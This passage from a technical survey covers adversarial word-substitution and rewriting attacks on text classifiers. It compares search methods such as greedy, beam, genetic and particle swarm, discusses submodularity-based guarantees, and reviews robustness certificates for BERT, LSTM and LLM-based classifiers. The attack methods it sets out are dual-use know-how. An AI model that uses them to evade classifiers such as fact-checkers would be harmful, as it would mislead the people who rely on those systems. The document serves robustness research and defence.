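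Participants often noticed the changes, though. They knew that a program might have replaced words in a text, and they flagged 60.3% of the altered texts.

Fact-checking is a harder test, because changing one name or date can make a true claim false. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which annotators judged 600 successful attacks, 100 from each of six teams. Two people compared each altered text with its original, and a third settled disagreements.

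Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, report on their own entry, which used beam search with candidates from a masked language model and could also delete words. Annotators judged that 7% of its texts kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Yet the attack succeeded every time on the same task against the classifier that most of these texts targeted, with an automatic similarity score of 0.84 out of 1. Another team, which replaced letters with look-alike characters, came last in the automatic ranking but did well with the human judges.

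*LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o instead of people to judge several word-swap attacks on BERT. GPT-4o rated 61–66% of the altered film reviews as keeping their meaning and 28–38% as fluent. A model can judge far more texts than five volunteers can, but GPT-4o is also a neural network. If a swap misleads it in the same way as BERT, it will wrongly judge that the review's meaning has changed.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) found evidence in the attackers' favour. Participants read an academic paper they knew someone had altered and had to pick out the paragraph that looked most tampered with. Synonym swaps were especially hard to find. But finding one suspicious paragraph in a long paper is difficult, and a change that nobody notices can still alter what the paper says.

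None of these audits covers the sentence paraphrases of Lei and colleagues, so the test with five readers remains the main evidence about them.

### Filters that look at the whole text

The choice of filter also affects the greedy guarantees. A filter that judges each replacement by itself, like the word filters of Lei and colleagues, only shortens the candidate list. The attacker removes the unacceptable replacements for each position before the search and can still combine the rest freely, with at most one per position and at most m in total. The allowed sets therefore still form a matroid, so if the objective is monotone and submodular, greedy search still achieves at least half of the best gain possible with the shorter list.

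Their joint attack has no such guarantee, because the sentence stage picks paraphrases without regard to the words they leave for the word stage to change. Suppose paraphrase P gains 0.5 and word changes can then add only 0.2, while paraphrase Q gains 0.4 and word changes can then add 1.5. The attack picks P and finishes with a gain of 0.7 instead of 1.9. A guarantee for the word stage would compare the result only with other word changes to the text containing P.

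Many attacks also check at every step that the whole altered text is still similar to the original, so whether a change is allowed depends on the changes already made. Chiang and Lee found that similarity falls as swaps accumulate, which means each swap leaves less room for later ones.

Suppose the similarity may fall by at most 0.10 in total. Change A lowers it by 0.10, and changes B and C lower it by 0.05 each. The attacker may make A alone, or B and C together, but can't add B or C to A. In a matroid, you can always add some member of a larger allowed set to a smaller one, so these allowed sets don't form a matroid.

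Greedy search can then do arbitrarily badly, even if the changes don't interact in the classifier. Suppose change A gains 1.0 and uses the whole allowance, while 20 other changes gain 0.9 each and use 0.005 each. Greedy search takes A and has to stop, although the other 20 would have gained 18 in total.

Suppose each change uses a fixed amount of similarity and each position has one candidate. The attacker can run a greedy search that picks changes by their gain per unit of similarity lost, then compare the result with the best single change and keep the better of the two. For a monotone submodular objective, this achieves at least half of 63%, or about 32%, of the best possible gain. However, real similarity scores come from neural networks, and the amount of similarity one swap uses can depend on the other swaps.

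Fluency checks cause another problem, because two changes may be acceptable only together. In "The film was dull", changing only "film" to "films" or only "was" to "were" breaks the grammar. Making both changes gives a correct sentence, but a search that checks the grammar after every change can't reach that sentence. If this is the only way to raise the score, greedy search gains nothing, however simple the classifier. Checking only the finished text would allow the intermediate steps, but the search might then end on a text that fails the check.

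The attacker could instead build the filter into the set function, so that f(S) is the best score among acceptable texts that change only positions in S. This f is still monotone, and the only remaining constraint is the budget. But it may no longer be submodular. In the example with A, B and C, let the gains be 3, 2 and 2, and suppose they simply add up:

| Positions open to change | Best acceptable changes | Gain |
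|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 |
| A and B | A | 3 |
| A and C | A | 3 |
| A, B and C | B and C | 4 |

When A is open, opening either B or C alone adds nothing, but opening both adds 1, so the submodularity ratio γ is zero. Without the filter, this function would be modular and greedy search would find the optimum.

TextFooler's passage check is less of a problem, because it compares only the 15 words centred on the latest change. If the changeable positions are at least eight words apart, each comparison includes only one of them, so the check again filters single replacements. A 100-word review can contain 13 such positions.

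In Morris and colleagues' tests, the filter on single words also prevented the most flips. With all the strict filters on, the attack flipped 5.3% of Yelp reviews. Removing the grammar checker raised this to 5.8%, removing the passage check to 22.9%, and removing the word-vector threshold to 74.6%. An attacker who wanted to keep the matroid could therefore use the strict word filter alone and still exclude most of the flips that lenient filters allow. This would produce about four times as many flips as using all the strict filters, and the passage check would have rejected most of them.

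## Greedy search compared with other black-box methods

Greedy search keeps one altered text and never undoes a change. Other black-box searches keep several texts at once, make some changes at random, or use a statistical model to decide which text to try next. They can find flips that greedy search misses, but they usually need many more queries.

A fair comparison of searches uses the same candidates and filters for each, because a looser filter can raise the success rate more than a better search does. Papers have often changed the search and the filters together. Yoo and colleagues note that the paper introducing TextFooler compared it with Alzantot and colleagues' attack, although the two attacks filtered their texts differently. For the same reason, *Benchmarking Search Algorithms for Generating NLP Adversarial Examples*, a documentation page for the TextAttack software library, advises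 against directly comparing the library's ready-made text attacks.

### Beam search

At each step, beam search tries every further change to each text it has kept, then keeps the b highest-scoring results, where b is the beam width. Greedy search is beam search with a width of one.

In the short review, beam search with a width of two finds the flip that greedy search misses, if we consider only the best replacement for each word. After the first step, the beam holds one text with "film" changed and one with "plot" changed. After the second step, the best text has both words changed and scores −1.0. The next best has "film" and one of the two harsh words changed and scores −1.1. Beam search keeps this second text, which greedy search would discard, and changing the other harsh word then raises the score to +0.4 and flips the label.

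After the first step, beam search with a width of eight needs up to eight times as many queries as greedy search. For the 100-word review with ten candidates per word and a budget of 20, this means up to 137,800 queries instead of 18,100.

A wider beam can still miss changes that have no effect alone. Suppose replacing two harsh words raises the objective only if both are replaced, while replacing any one of eight other words raises it by 0.01. A beam of width eight keeps those eight single-word changes after the first step, so with a budget of two changes the search never tries replacing both harsh words.

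### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

Yoo and colleagues ran the genetic algorithm from Alzantot and colleagues with a population of 60 altered texts for up to 20 generations. Each text in the initial population has one random word changed to its best replacement. To produce the next generation, the algorithm picks pairs of texts, favouring those with high target scores, and combines each pair into a child that takes every word from one parent or the other. It then picks another random word in the child, tries all of its replacements and keeps the best. It also carries the highest-scoring text into the next generation unchanged.

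A genetic algorithm can drop earlier changes, because a child may not inherit all of its parents' changes. It can also find joint effects by chance. Suppose a review has 50 words that can be changed, and changes have no effect unless two particular harsh words are both changed. Each generation changes about one more word per text, so after ten generations each text has about ten changed words. Roughly 4% of the texts then have both harsh words changed, and a population of 60 probably includes at least one of them. A text that flips the prediction this way would also contain about eight pointless changes, although pruning could remove them.

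Zang and colleagues introduced particle swarm optimisation to text attacks in 2020. The method also uses a population of texts, but it stores the best version of each text so far and the best version in the whole population. At each iteration it randomly picks one of the possible one-word changes to each text, with probabilities that depend on the scores. It then copies some words from the two stored versions into each text, which pulls the population towards texts that have scored well.

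The swarm can need many more queries than the genetic algorithm because it tests the changes at every position. With 60 texts, 20 iterations and ten candidates per word, the genetic algorithm needs at most about 12,000 queries, while the swarm could need 1.2 million for a 100-word text. Both usually stop much sooner because they find a text that changes the model's prediction.

### Bayesian optimisation

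Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the scores measured so far and uses it to choose the next query. For each untested text, the model predicts a score and estimates how wrong that prediction may be. Texts that share many words tend to get similar predictions, so each query also provides information about texts the attacker hasn't tried.

Suppose the best score so far is −1.0. The model predicts −1.1 for text A, with a typical error of 0.05, and −1.3 for text B, with a typical error of 0.6. If the errors are normally distributed, B has a 31% chance of beating the best score, compared with 2% for A. The search would therefore query B, although its predicted score is lower.

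Lee and colleagues applied Bayesian optimisation to text and other discrete sequences in 2022. It suits attackers who need to limit their queries, because it replaces some queries with computation on the attacker's side. But an exact fit of the standard model, a Gaussian process, takes about eight times as long when the number of measured scores doubles. Yoo and colleagues' comparison predates Lee and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show how Bayesian optimisation would have done on the same texts.

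### One search space for every method

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 sentences from film reviews. They also attacked BERT, but not the LSTM, on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, where the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Candidate replacement words came from word vectors, WordNet or HowNet, a dictionary that breaks words down into basic units of meaning. Combining these three sources with the models and datasets gave 15 comparisons. Every search used the same filters, including a minimum similarity of 0.9 between the original and altered texts.

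The table shows results for BERT on Yelp reviews with candidates from word vectors. The query counts are averages over successful attacks, and the last column covers only reviews that every method flipped.

| Search | Success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% |
| Beam, width 4 | 42.0% | 2,857 | 3.3% |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% |
| Importance ranking, by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 6.9% |
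| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% |

The swarm method flipped the most labels, but it needed 25 times as many queries as greedy search and changed about twice as many words. Importance ranking used less than a quarter as many queries as greedy search, and its success rate was 5.8 percentage points lower. The genetic algorithm did worse than greedy search despite using six times as many queries.

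Greedy and beam search change few words because they always take the changes that help most. The random steps in the genetic algorithm and the swarm add changes that contribute little. Texts with fewer changes also read more naturally as measured by perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to a language model. Perplexity rose by 21.5% under greedy search and 47.3% under the swarm.

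The best method depends on how many queries the attacker is allowed. On both review datasets, importance ranking did best when the limit was low. Greedy and beam search overtook it at higher limits, while the genetic algorithm and the swarm did worse. At the lowest limits, changing words in random order beat the deletion-based ranking, which uses one query per word before it replaces anything. On SNLI, the ranking often didn't save enough later queries to make up for these initial ones. With word-vector candidates against BERT, greedy search averaged seven queries per success, compared with 22 for the ranking.

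The advantage of the more expensive searches also depends on the texts and candidates:

| Data and candidates, BERT | Greedy | Beam, width 8 | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, word vectors | 39.5% | 42.7% | 47.2% |
| Yelp, WordNet | 63.2% | 67.3% | 74.9% |
| Yelp, HowNet | 93.2% | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Film reviews, word vectors | 20.6% | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Film reviews, WordNet | 59.4% | 65.8% | 65.4% |
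| Film reviews, HowNet | 78.6% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| SNLI, word vectors | 19.8% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| SNLI, WordNet | 49.6% | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| SNLI, HowNet | 87.3% | 89.4% | 89.1% |

Over all 15 comparisons, particle swarm optimisation had an average success rate 1.2 percentage points higher than beam search with a width of eight. The average advantage was 2.8 points on the long Yelp reviews and 0.1 on the short texts. Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and importance ranking for longer ones. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search and particle swarm optimisation.

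### Does the small gap point to submodularity?

In an appendix on future work, Yoo and colleagues write that their findings suggest attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. They refer to their discussion section, which doesn't mention submodularity, but they probably mean the small gap between greedy and beam search. Against BERT, a beam of eight gained only 0.3 to 6.4 points over greedy search. If many changes helped only in combination, beam search should often find flips that greedy search misses, because it keeps several partial solutions.

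The gap is weak evidence, partly because greedy and beam search are identical at the first step. When one change is enough to flip the model's prediction, both succeed on the same texts, and the result tells us nothing about how changes interact. Many of the SNLI attacks probably needed only one change, since with word-vector candidates each search changed 5.6% of the words on average, or about one word in a typical pair of sentences.

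When an attack needs several changes, both searches can miss the same joint effects, as in the example with the harsh pair. The LSTM results also suggest that a small gap can occur without submodularity. Liu and colleagues tested an LSTM and found an exactly submodular objective for almost none of the texts. Yet on the two review datasets, a beam of eight gained 1.1 points over greedy search against the LSTM and 3.3 against BERT, as would be expected if the LSTM were the more nearly submodular of the two.

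The share of texts whose label could be flipped is unknown, because there were too many altered versions to check, but the swarm search's results give a minimum. On Yelp reviews with WordNet candidates, the swarm search flipped 74.9% of BERT's labels and greedy search flipped 63.2%, so greedy search missed a possible flip in at least 11.7% of the reviews.

Those misses don't prove that returns fail to diminish, either, because greedy search can miss a flip even when the objective is submodular. Yoo and colleagues also set no limit on the number of changed words, so searches stopped mainly because of the filter on the similarity of the whole text. Such a filter can make greedy search fail even when the effects of all the changes add up. The comparison therefore can't separate interactions inside the classifier from the effects of the filter.

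### Simple heuristics

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) argue that these tests leave too little room for any search method to do much better than the others. They attacked BERT with several simple methods and compared them with the searches from Yoo and colleagues' study. One method goes through the words in random order, tries one random replacement for each, and keeps it if the target score rises. Another always tries the permitted replacement that is least similar to the original word. A third repeats the random method until the label flips or it reaches a limit and, unlike the other searches, can replace the same word more than once.

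The table shows their results on film reviews, first with the usual filters and then with all filters removed.

| Search | Success, filtered | Queries, filtered | Success, unfiltered | Queries, unfiltered | Words changed, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam, width 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100% | 4,010 | 10.5% |
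| One random pass | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Least similar word | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
| Repeated random | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |

With the filters on, repeated random replacement used less than half as many queries as greedy search and came within 3.3 points of it. Berger and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of candidate words. A replacement had to have a word-vector similarity of at least 0.9, and at that threshold the average word in the vocabulary has only 0.72 possible replacements. The other filters remove some of these. When a sentence has only a few permitted changes, even a random search soon tries most of them.

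This gives another explanation for the small gap between greedy and beam search. All the methods test nearly the same texts when there are very few candidates, and they flip every label when there are no filters, so we can't tell from either case whether one search handles interactions better than another. The WordNet candidates in Yoo and colleagues' study lie between these extremes, and the gap there is larger. Against BERT, a beam of eight beat greedy search by an average of 4.5 points with WordNet, compared with 1.6 with word vectors and 2.4 with HowNet.

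Berger and colleagues conclude that the standard tests are too easy, and their filters too strict, for useful research on search methods. But their results don't show that search is unnecessary. Without filters, repeated random replacement changed 37.5% of the words, four times as many as greedy search, so a reader would be far more likely to notice. The random method still uses the target score to decide which changes to keep, and saves queries by accepting any improvement instead of looking for the largest. All their tests used short texts, whereas the swarm's advantage in Yoo and colleagues' study came from long ones.

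### Attacking an explanation instead of a label

The choice of search may matter more when the attacker targets the explanation of a classifier's decision. Burger and Walter (2025), in *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods*, attacked LIME, a program that explains a decision by ranking the words in a text by importance. LIME removes random words from the text many times, records how the classifier responds, and fits a simple model to the results. The attacker tries to change LIME's ranking while keeping the label and the meaning of the text.

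An explanation has no label to flip, so Burger and Walter counted an attack as successful when the similarity between the old and new rankings fell to a set threshold. They tested nine similarity measures and four thresholds on two datasets. A genetic algorithm with a population of ten succeeded more often than the earlier greedy method in 40 of the 72 comparisons, less often in 14 and equally often in 18. On descriptions of medical symptoms, the genetic algorithm succeeded 45% of the time under one measure at the strictest threshold, compared with 9% for the greedy method. Under another measure and a looser threshold, the greedy method succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 50% for the genetic algorithm.

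The genetic algorithm took about 250% more time per text. Burger and Walter tested only 20 texts from each dataset, so one extra success changes a rate by about five points. Their greedy method used a form of importance ranking rather than full greedy search. This agrees with Yoo and colleagues' results for ordinary attacks, where the genetic algorithm had a higher success rate than deletion-based ranking in 14 of 15 comparisons, but a higher rate than full greedy search in only 10.

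### When the attacker sees only the label

Many services return a label without a probability, and attacks on them are called hard-label attacks. Greedy search then has no intermediate scores to guide it, because the target score is effectively 0 until the label flips and 1 afterwards. If a flip needs at least two changes, no single change raises the score, so the submodularity ratio is zero.

Most hard-label methods first replace random words with synonyms until the label flips, then bring the text closer to the original while keeping the wrong label. Some use a genetic algorithm for the second stage. Others use the labels of nearby texts to estimate which direction in the space of word vectors leads to the decision boundary.

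The random first stage largely determines whether such an attack succeeds, and the second stage mainly improves the text. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list results for four of these methods against BERT on SNLI. With 1,000 queries each, all four reduced the classifier's accuracy to 1.3%, but the altered texts' similarity to the originals ranged from 0.35 to 0.54.

*LBA* criticises existing hard-label attacks for being greedy in the second stage, because they settle one position and don't return to it. Its own search repeatedly picks one of the changed positions at random and proposes another synonym there. It estimates how promising the new text is from its similarity to the original, its fluency, and how often changes at that position have appeared in texts with a flipped label. The search usually queries promising texts but sometimes tries a less promising one. It can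 revise a position many times, but it can't change a position that the random first stage left unchanged, even if doing so would help.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead. It searches for a small group of words that keeps the label stable when other words are randomly masked. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great" and then adds "character". It then replaces the words in this group with synonyms, which should flip the label.

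Masking many random sets of words turns yes/no answers into a graded score, the share of masked texts that keep their label. The method uses greedy search to increase this score, adding one word at a time to its group. Liang and colleagues note that beam search might find better groups but would need more queries.

### Classifiers built on language models

Liang and colleagues also tested two newer language models as classifiers, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3. They used Qwen2.5 with and without fine-tuning (extra training on labelled examples of the task), and Gemma 3 only without it. They gave each of eight hard-label attacks 100 queries per text. The table shows PivotAttack's success rate, with the range for the other seven attacks in brackets.

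| Classifier | Yelp reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% (5.8–9.7%) | 47.5% (36.3–41.3%) |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% (2.9–3.7%) | 32.1% (24.5–30.0%) |
| Qwen2.5, not fine-tuned | 16.1% (12.5–14.1%) | 44.1% (35.1–43.1%) |
| Gemma 3, not fine-tuned | 39.8% (23.3–38.6%) | 62.2% (51.2–60.3%) |

On Yelp reviews, the choice of classifier affected attack success much more than the choice of search method. PivotAttack was ten times as successful against Gemma 3 as against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, while the best and worst attacks on any one classifier differed by less than a factor of two. Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to attack on both datasets.

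A high success rate can also mean that the classifier's labels were already unstable. When Qwen2.5 sorted questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic without fine-tuning, every attack flipped more than 82% of its labels. PivotAttack flipped 93.5% while changing 1.1% of the words. If almost any small edit changes the label, a high success rate is weak evidence that the search method is good.

When the attacker can see probabilities, importance ranking still does well if it has good candidate replacements. Chen and colleagues' attack ranks words by the effect of deleting each one, then tries replacing the top three in order, with up to 40 suggestions from BERT for each. Before the attack, the team used reinforcement learning to train BERT's final layers to suggest words that lower the target classifier's confidence.

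On one of the two test sets of MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, the attack reduced the accuracy of a BERT classifier to 0.9% with an average of 15 queries, while TextFooler reduced it to 9.6% with 78. The same search with suggestions from an untrained BERT reduced accuracy to 3.0% with 14 queries. Since this version also used far fewer queries than TextFooler, most of the reduction in queries came from using BERT's suggestions, not from the training.

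These figures exclude the queries used for training. The attack also had much more freedom than a synonym attack, because the chosen settings didn't reward preserving the meaning and no filter checked the grammar. In one example, the attack changed "people." to "peopleg". A fair test of the search would give TextFooler the same candidates.

### Rewriting with a language model

A language model can also rewrite the whole text instead of replacing individual words. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) tests such an attack on four systems that look up evidence for a short claim and label it true or false. The attack uses two language-model agents. The first rewrites the claim, automatic checks test whether the new version is coherent and still makes the same assertion, and the system under attack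 labels it. If the attempt fails, the second agent revises the first one's instructions. The attacker sees only the labels and may make ten queries per claim.

The attack succeeded on 20–40% of claims against the systems built on modern language models, and on 97% against an older system that searches a fixed collection for matching words. Without the second agent, it still succeeded on 15–36% of claims against the modern systems, so most of the effect came from the rewriting itself.

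Word-level attacks succeeded at most 3.9% of the time against the modern systems, but they faced a harder task because they need probabilities, which these systems don't provide. Bethany and colleagues therefore ran the attacks against substitute models and submitted the resulting texts to the real systems, and they acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The low success rate shows that the word changes rarely carried over from one model to another, but it doesn't measure how well greedy search would work with direct access to scores. The rewriting attack also depends on automatic checks of meaning, and human judgements of altered claims in the CheckThat! competition showed that automatic scores can be unreliable.

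The theory of submodular functions is of little use for analysing attacks that replace the whole text, because there is only one position to change and an almost unlimited number of candidates for it. Greedy search finds the best single change by definition, but only by trying every candidate, which is impossible here. The main difficulty is generating good rewrites rather than choosing which positions to change.

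Attacks can also combine search with rewriting. Bethany and colleagues describe an earlier attack, TREPAT, in which a language model proposes rewrites and a beam search uses the classifier's probabilities to choose among them. Researchers who test their own models can run much wider searches. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) uses a beam of 16 and tests 256 texts per step for up to 512 steps, or up to 131,072 texts per attack. Rather than classifiers, it targets search systems and reward models, which score a language model's answers.

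Greedy word search is still competitive when the attacker can see probabilities and wants to change only a few words. For attackers who see only labels and have about ten queries, rewriting has the stronger results so far, though those results come from attacks on systems that also retrieve evidence. No published study appears to have repeated Yoo and colleagues' comparison on a large language model, with the same candidates and filters for every search method. To include rewriting, such a study could have a language model propose a fixed list of paraphrases for each sentence, then let greedy search, beam search and swarm search choose from the same lists.

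## What a failed search says about robustness

An altered text that flips a classifier's label proves that the classifier has a weakness, but a failed search may mean either that no flip exists within the budget or that the search missed one. Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvCat*, ran three searches against fake-news detectors, changing up to 10% of the words in short political statements. One detector, a convolutional network, labelled about 61% of the statements correctly before the attacks, 33% after a bandit search, 20% after full greedy search and 16% after stochastic greedy search. The bandit search therefore missed an existing flip on at least 17% of the statements.

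Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, point out that a failed search rules out flips only among the candidates it had. Running the same search on more texts doesn't change this. If it fails on all 200 texts in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than 1.5% of similar texts, but a different search might succeed on many more.

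A certificate is a proof that no permitted set of changes can flip the label of a particular text. If the objective is monotone and submodular, the gains that greedy search measures can provide a certificate.

### An upper limit from the remaining gains

The first two steps of the greedy proof work for any set S, whether or not greedy search chose it. They limit the joint gain from the best set, O, to the sum of what its members would each add to S alone. Since O has only m members, that sum can't exceed the m largest gains available:

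f(O) ≤ f(S ∪ O) ≤ f(S) + the sum of the m largest values of f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S).

If the right-hand side is below the score needed for a flip, no m changes can flip the label.

In the earlier example with three words and five features, suppose the budget is two and the margin is 4.2. Greedy search changes word 3 and then word 1, for a gain of 3.1. The only word left would add 1.0, so no pair of changes can gain more than 4.1, and the label is safe. The general 63% guarantee gives a limit of 3.1/0.632, or 4.9, which leaves a flip possible. (The exact guarantee for two changes, 75%, gives 4.13, which is only just low enough.)

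The difference can be larger for longer texts. Suppose greedy search makes ten changes to a 100-word review and gains 1.5, the margin is 2.0, and no remaining change would add more than 0.03. The best ten changes can then gain at most 1.5 + 10 × 0.03 = 1.8, so they can't flip the label. The guarantee for ten changes limits the gain only to 1.5/0.651, or about 2.3, which is more than the margin.

*Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) traces this kind of bound to Minoux's 1978 paper and notes that it can be much tighter than the general guarantee. It also takes little extra computation, because full greedy search already measures all the remaining gains before each change. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) computes a bound for every set that greedy search passes through and keeps the lowest. In the three-word example, the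 first round is enough, since the two largest gains are 2.1 and 2.0. The stored gains from lazy evaluation also give a valid bound, because under submodularity they are never lower than the current gains, but this bound may be looser.

### Tighter limits

The simple limit is too high because it is calculated as if the attacker could keep every change in S and make m more. Zhang, Tang and Tang (2026), in *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization*, subtract the least that f could lose when the attacker drops enough changes to get back within the budget. In the three-word example, a pair that includes word 2 must leave out word 1 or word 3. Dropping word 3 from the full set of three lowers f by 0.1, and dropping word 1 lowers it by 1.0. Subtracting the smaller loss reduces the limit from 4.1 to 4.0, which equals the best pair's gain.

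The simple limit also ignores overlap among the remaining changes. In an earlier example, ten words all raised the same feature by 1, ten others each raised a different feature by 0.9, and the budget was ten. Before any change, the simple limit is 10, the sum of the ten largest gains. Zhang and colleagues' second method goes down the list of gains and caps the running total at what the words listed so far could achieve together. The ten words that share a feature gain only 1 between them, so they count as one change, and the other nine changes add 0.9 each. The limit falls to 9.1, which again equals the best possible gain.

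In *A Primal-Dual Analysis of Monotone Submodular Maximization*, Chakrabarty and Cote (2023) give an algorithm that has the usual 63% guarantee and also produces an upper limit for the particular problem it solves. They also derive such limits for matroid constraints, which include the rule of one replacement per position.

### Several candidates per word

These limits require the true values of f. A search that keeps its earlier replacements fixed may underestimate a gain, which can make the limit too low and the certificate false.

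For the max-pooling network whose score is submodular over pairs of position and replacement, a developer can avoid this problem by computing the gains from the filter responses. The sum must then include positions that the search has already changed. In the example with filters A to E, the first candidate for word 1 gains 2.9, and changing word 2 or word 3 then adds nothing. Counting only the unchanged positions would give a limit of 2.9, which is too low because the best three changes gain 4. The second candidate for word 1 would still add 2 if both candidates could be present, so the correct limit is 4.9. The developer has to calculate that gain from the filters, because no text contains both candidates and so no query can measure it.

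The certificate also covers only the listed candidates. If an attacker knows a synonym that isn't on the list, the developer has to compute a new certificate that includes it.

### When γ is unknown

If returns diminish only approximately, the separate gains can understate the joint gain by a factor of up to 1/γ, where γ is the submodularity ratio. The limit becomes

f(O) ≤ f(S) + (1/γ) × the sum of the m largest marginal gains.

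For the 100-word review, the remaining gains add up to 0.3 and greedy search falls 0.5 short of the margin. The certificate therefore holds only if γ is above 0.6. In the three-word example with a margin of 4.2, γ would have to be above 0.91.

Assuming submodularity when it doesn't hold can produce a false certificate. In the short review with a budget of three, the logit reaches −1.0 once "film" and "plot" are open. Opening either "dull" or "terrible" next would add 0.1, so the simple limit is −0.8, which appears to rule out a flip. But changing "film", "dull" and "terrible" raises the logit to +0.4 and makes the review positive.

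Nobody has proven a lower bound on γ for word replacements in an ordinary transformer. An estimate from a sample can be too high, and dividing by it would give a limit that the attacker might be able to exceed. Without a lower bound, even a greedy search that ends far from the decision boundary provides no certificate of this kind.

### Certificates based on smoothness

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (2022), Bao, Han and colleagues propose certifying classifiers by greedily exploring possible changes. Exact certification is NP-hard, but they state that their method works for any measurable classifier that meets a mild smoothness constraint. They also use information theory to identify what makes a classifier vulnerable, and their experiments with deep networks on safety-critical data confirm that these factors matter.

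*AdvCat*, which shares four authors with that paper, describes in detail a smoothness condition that limits how far the classifier's output can depart from a linear approximation. Orsini and colleagues use this condition to derive a lower bound on γ, and then a guarantee for greedy search on the final gap between the probabilities of the correct label and the most probable wrong one.

The guarantee for greedy search would give a simple certificate of robustness if γ were known. If the correct label still leads by more than e^(−γ) after the search, no permitted set of changes can flip it. The required lead is 37 percentage points for γ = 1, 61 for γ = 0.5, and 90 for γ = 0.1.

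The lower bound on γ is false as stated, however. Suppose an attacker can insert either of two features, with s and t equal to 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and the probability of the wrong label is

0.3 + 0.25 × (s² + t² + 1.8st − s − t).

Inserting either feature alone leaves this probability at 30%, but inserting both raises it to 75%. The true γ is therefore zero, while the formula in *AdvCat* gives at least 0.65. The formula uses the length of the gradient but not its direction, and here the gradient predicts that each insertion will lower the probability. A smoothness condition can support a greedy certificate only if it also limits how much the effect of two whole changes made together can exceed the sum of their separate effects.

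The attacks in *AdvCat* are still evidence of weakness. On longer news articles, greedy search reduced the accuracy of four detectors to between 13% and 55% when it could paraphrase up to 35% of the sentences. These successful attacks are valid even if the theorem is false, but the search does not prove that the detectors are robust on the articles where it failed.

### Searching in order of cost

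*Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) instead uses A* search to find the flip with the lowest total weight. The method treats altered inputs as points in a network, linked by single changes that each have a weight. At each step, it explores the input with the lowest sum of the weight so far and the estimated weight still needed for a flip. If the estimate is never too high, the first flip it finds has the lowest possible total weight. If all changes have equal weight and this flip takes six, then no set of five changes would work.

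The estimate comes from a guarantee about continuous inputs, such as how far the word vectors must move before the label can change. This distance is easy to calculate for a linear classifier, but for a deep network the developer needs another certification method to provide it. If the estimate is much too low, the search may still have to examine an exponential number of texts.

### Interval bounds

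Interval bounds avoid searching through combinations of replacements. Jia and colleagues applied them to word substitutions in 2019. For each word, the method draws a box around its vector and the vectors of all its permitted replacements. It then calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could have if every word vector could lie anywhere in its box. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no combination of replacements can change the prediction.

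The certificate does not limit how many words may change at once. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) defines the protected texts as all combinations of the listed synonyms. For a 20-word text with ten candidate synonyms per word, one certificate covers about 6.7 × 10²⁰ altered texts.

A drawback of the interval method is that its boxes contain points that correspond to no word. Suppose a word's vector is (1, 0), its only synonym has the vector (0, 1), and the network adds the two coordinates. The result is 1 for both words, but the box includes (1, 1), so the method allows for a result of 2. Such errors accumulate over many words and layers, and the method may fail to certify a text that is safe. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) describes interval methods as conservative and often computationally demanding.

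### Bounds on slopes and curvature

Bouri and colleagues instead limit how fast a network's output can change. Their method computes an upper bound Mⱼ on the size of each first derivative and an upper bound Tⱼₖ on each second derivative. If a replacement shifts the coordinates of the input by δⱼ, the output can change by at most

Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

They add both sets of bounds to the training objective, so the network learns to classify correctly while keeping its slopes and curvature small. For LSTMs and convolutional networks, they report up to 23.4% higher certified accuracy than earlier methods, with competitive accuracy on unaltered texts. Their best certified accuracy on the Yahoo dataset was 90.7%. That figure covers only replacements from the synonym list, which contains each word's nearest neighbours within a set distance, and a longer list would be harder to certify.

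The second derivatives matter especially for greedy search because they limit how much word changes can interact. Summing Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ| over the coordinates j of one word and k of another gives the most that replacing both words could add beyond their separate effects. Let τ be the largest such sum for any two words. Then m changes can gain at most the sum of the m largest single-word gains plus τ × m(m − 1)/2. If the gains from the five best single changes to a review add up to 1.6 and τ is 0.03, no five changes can gain more than 1.6 + 10 × 0.03 = 1.9.

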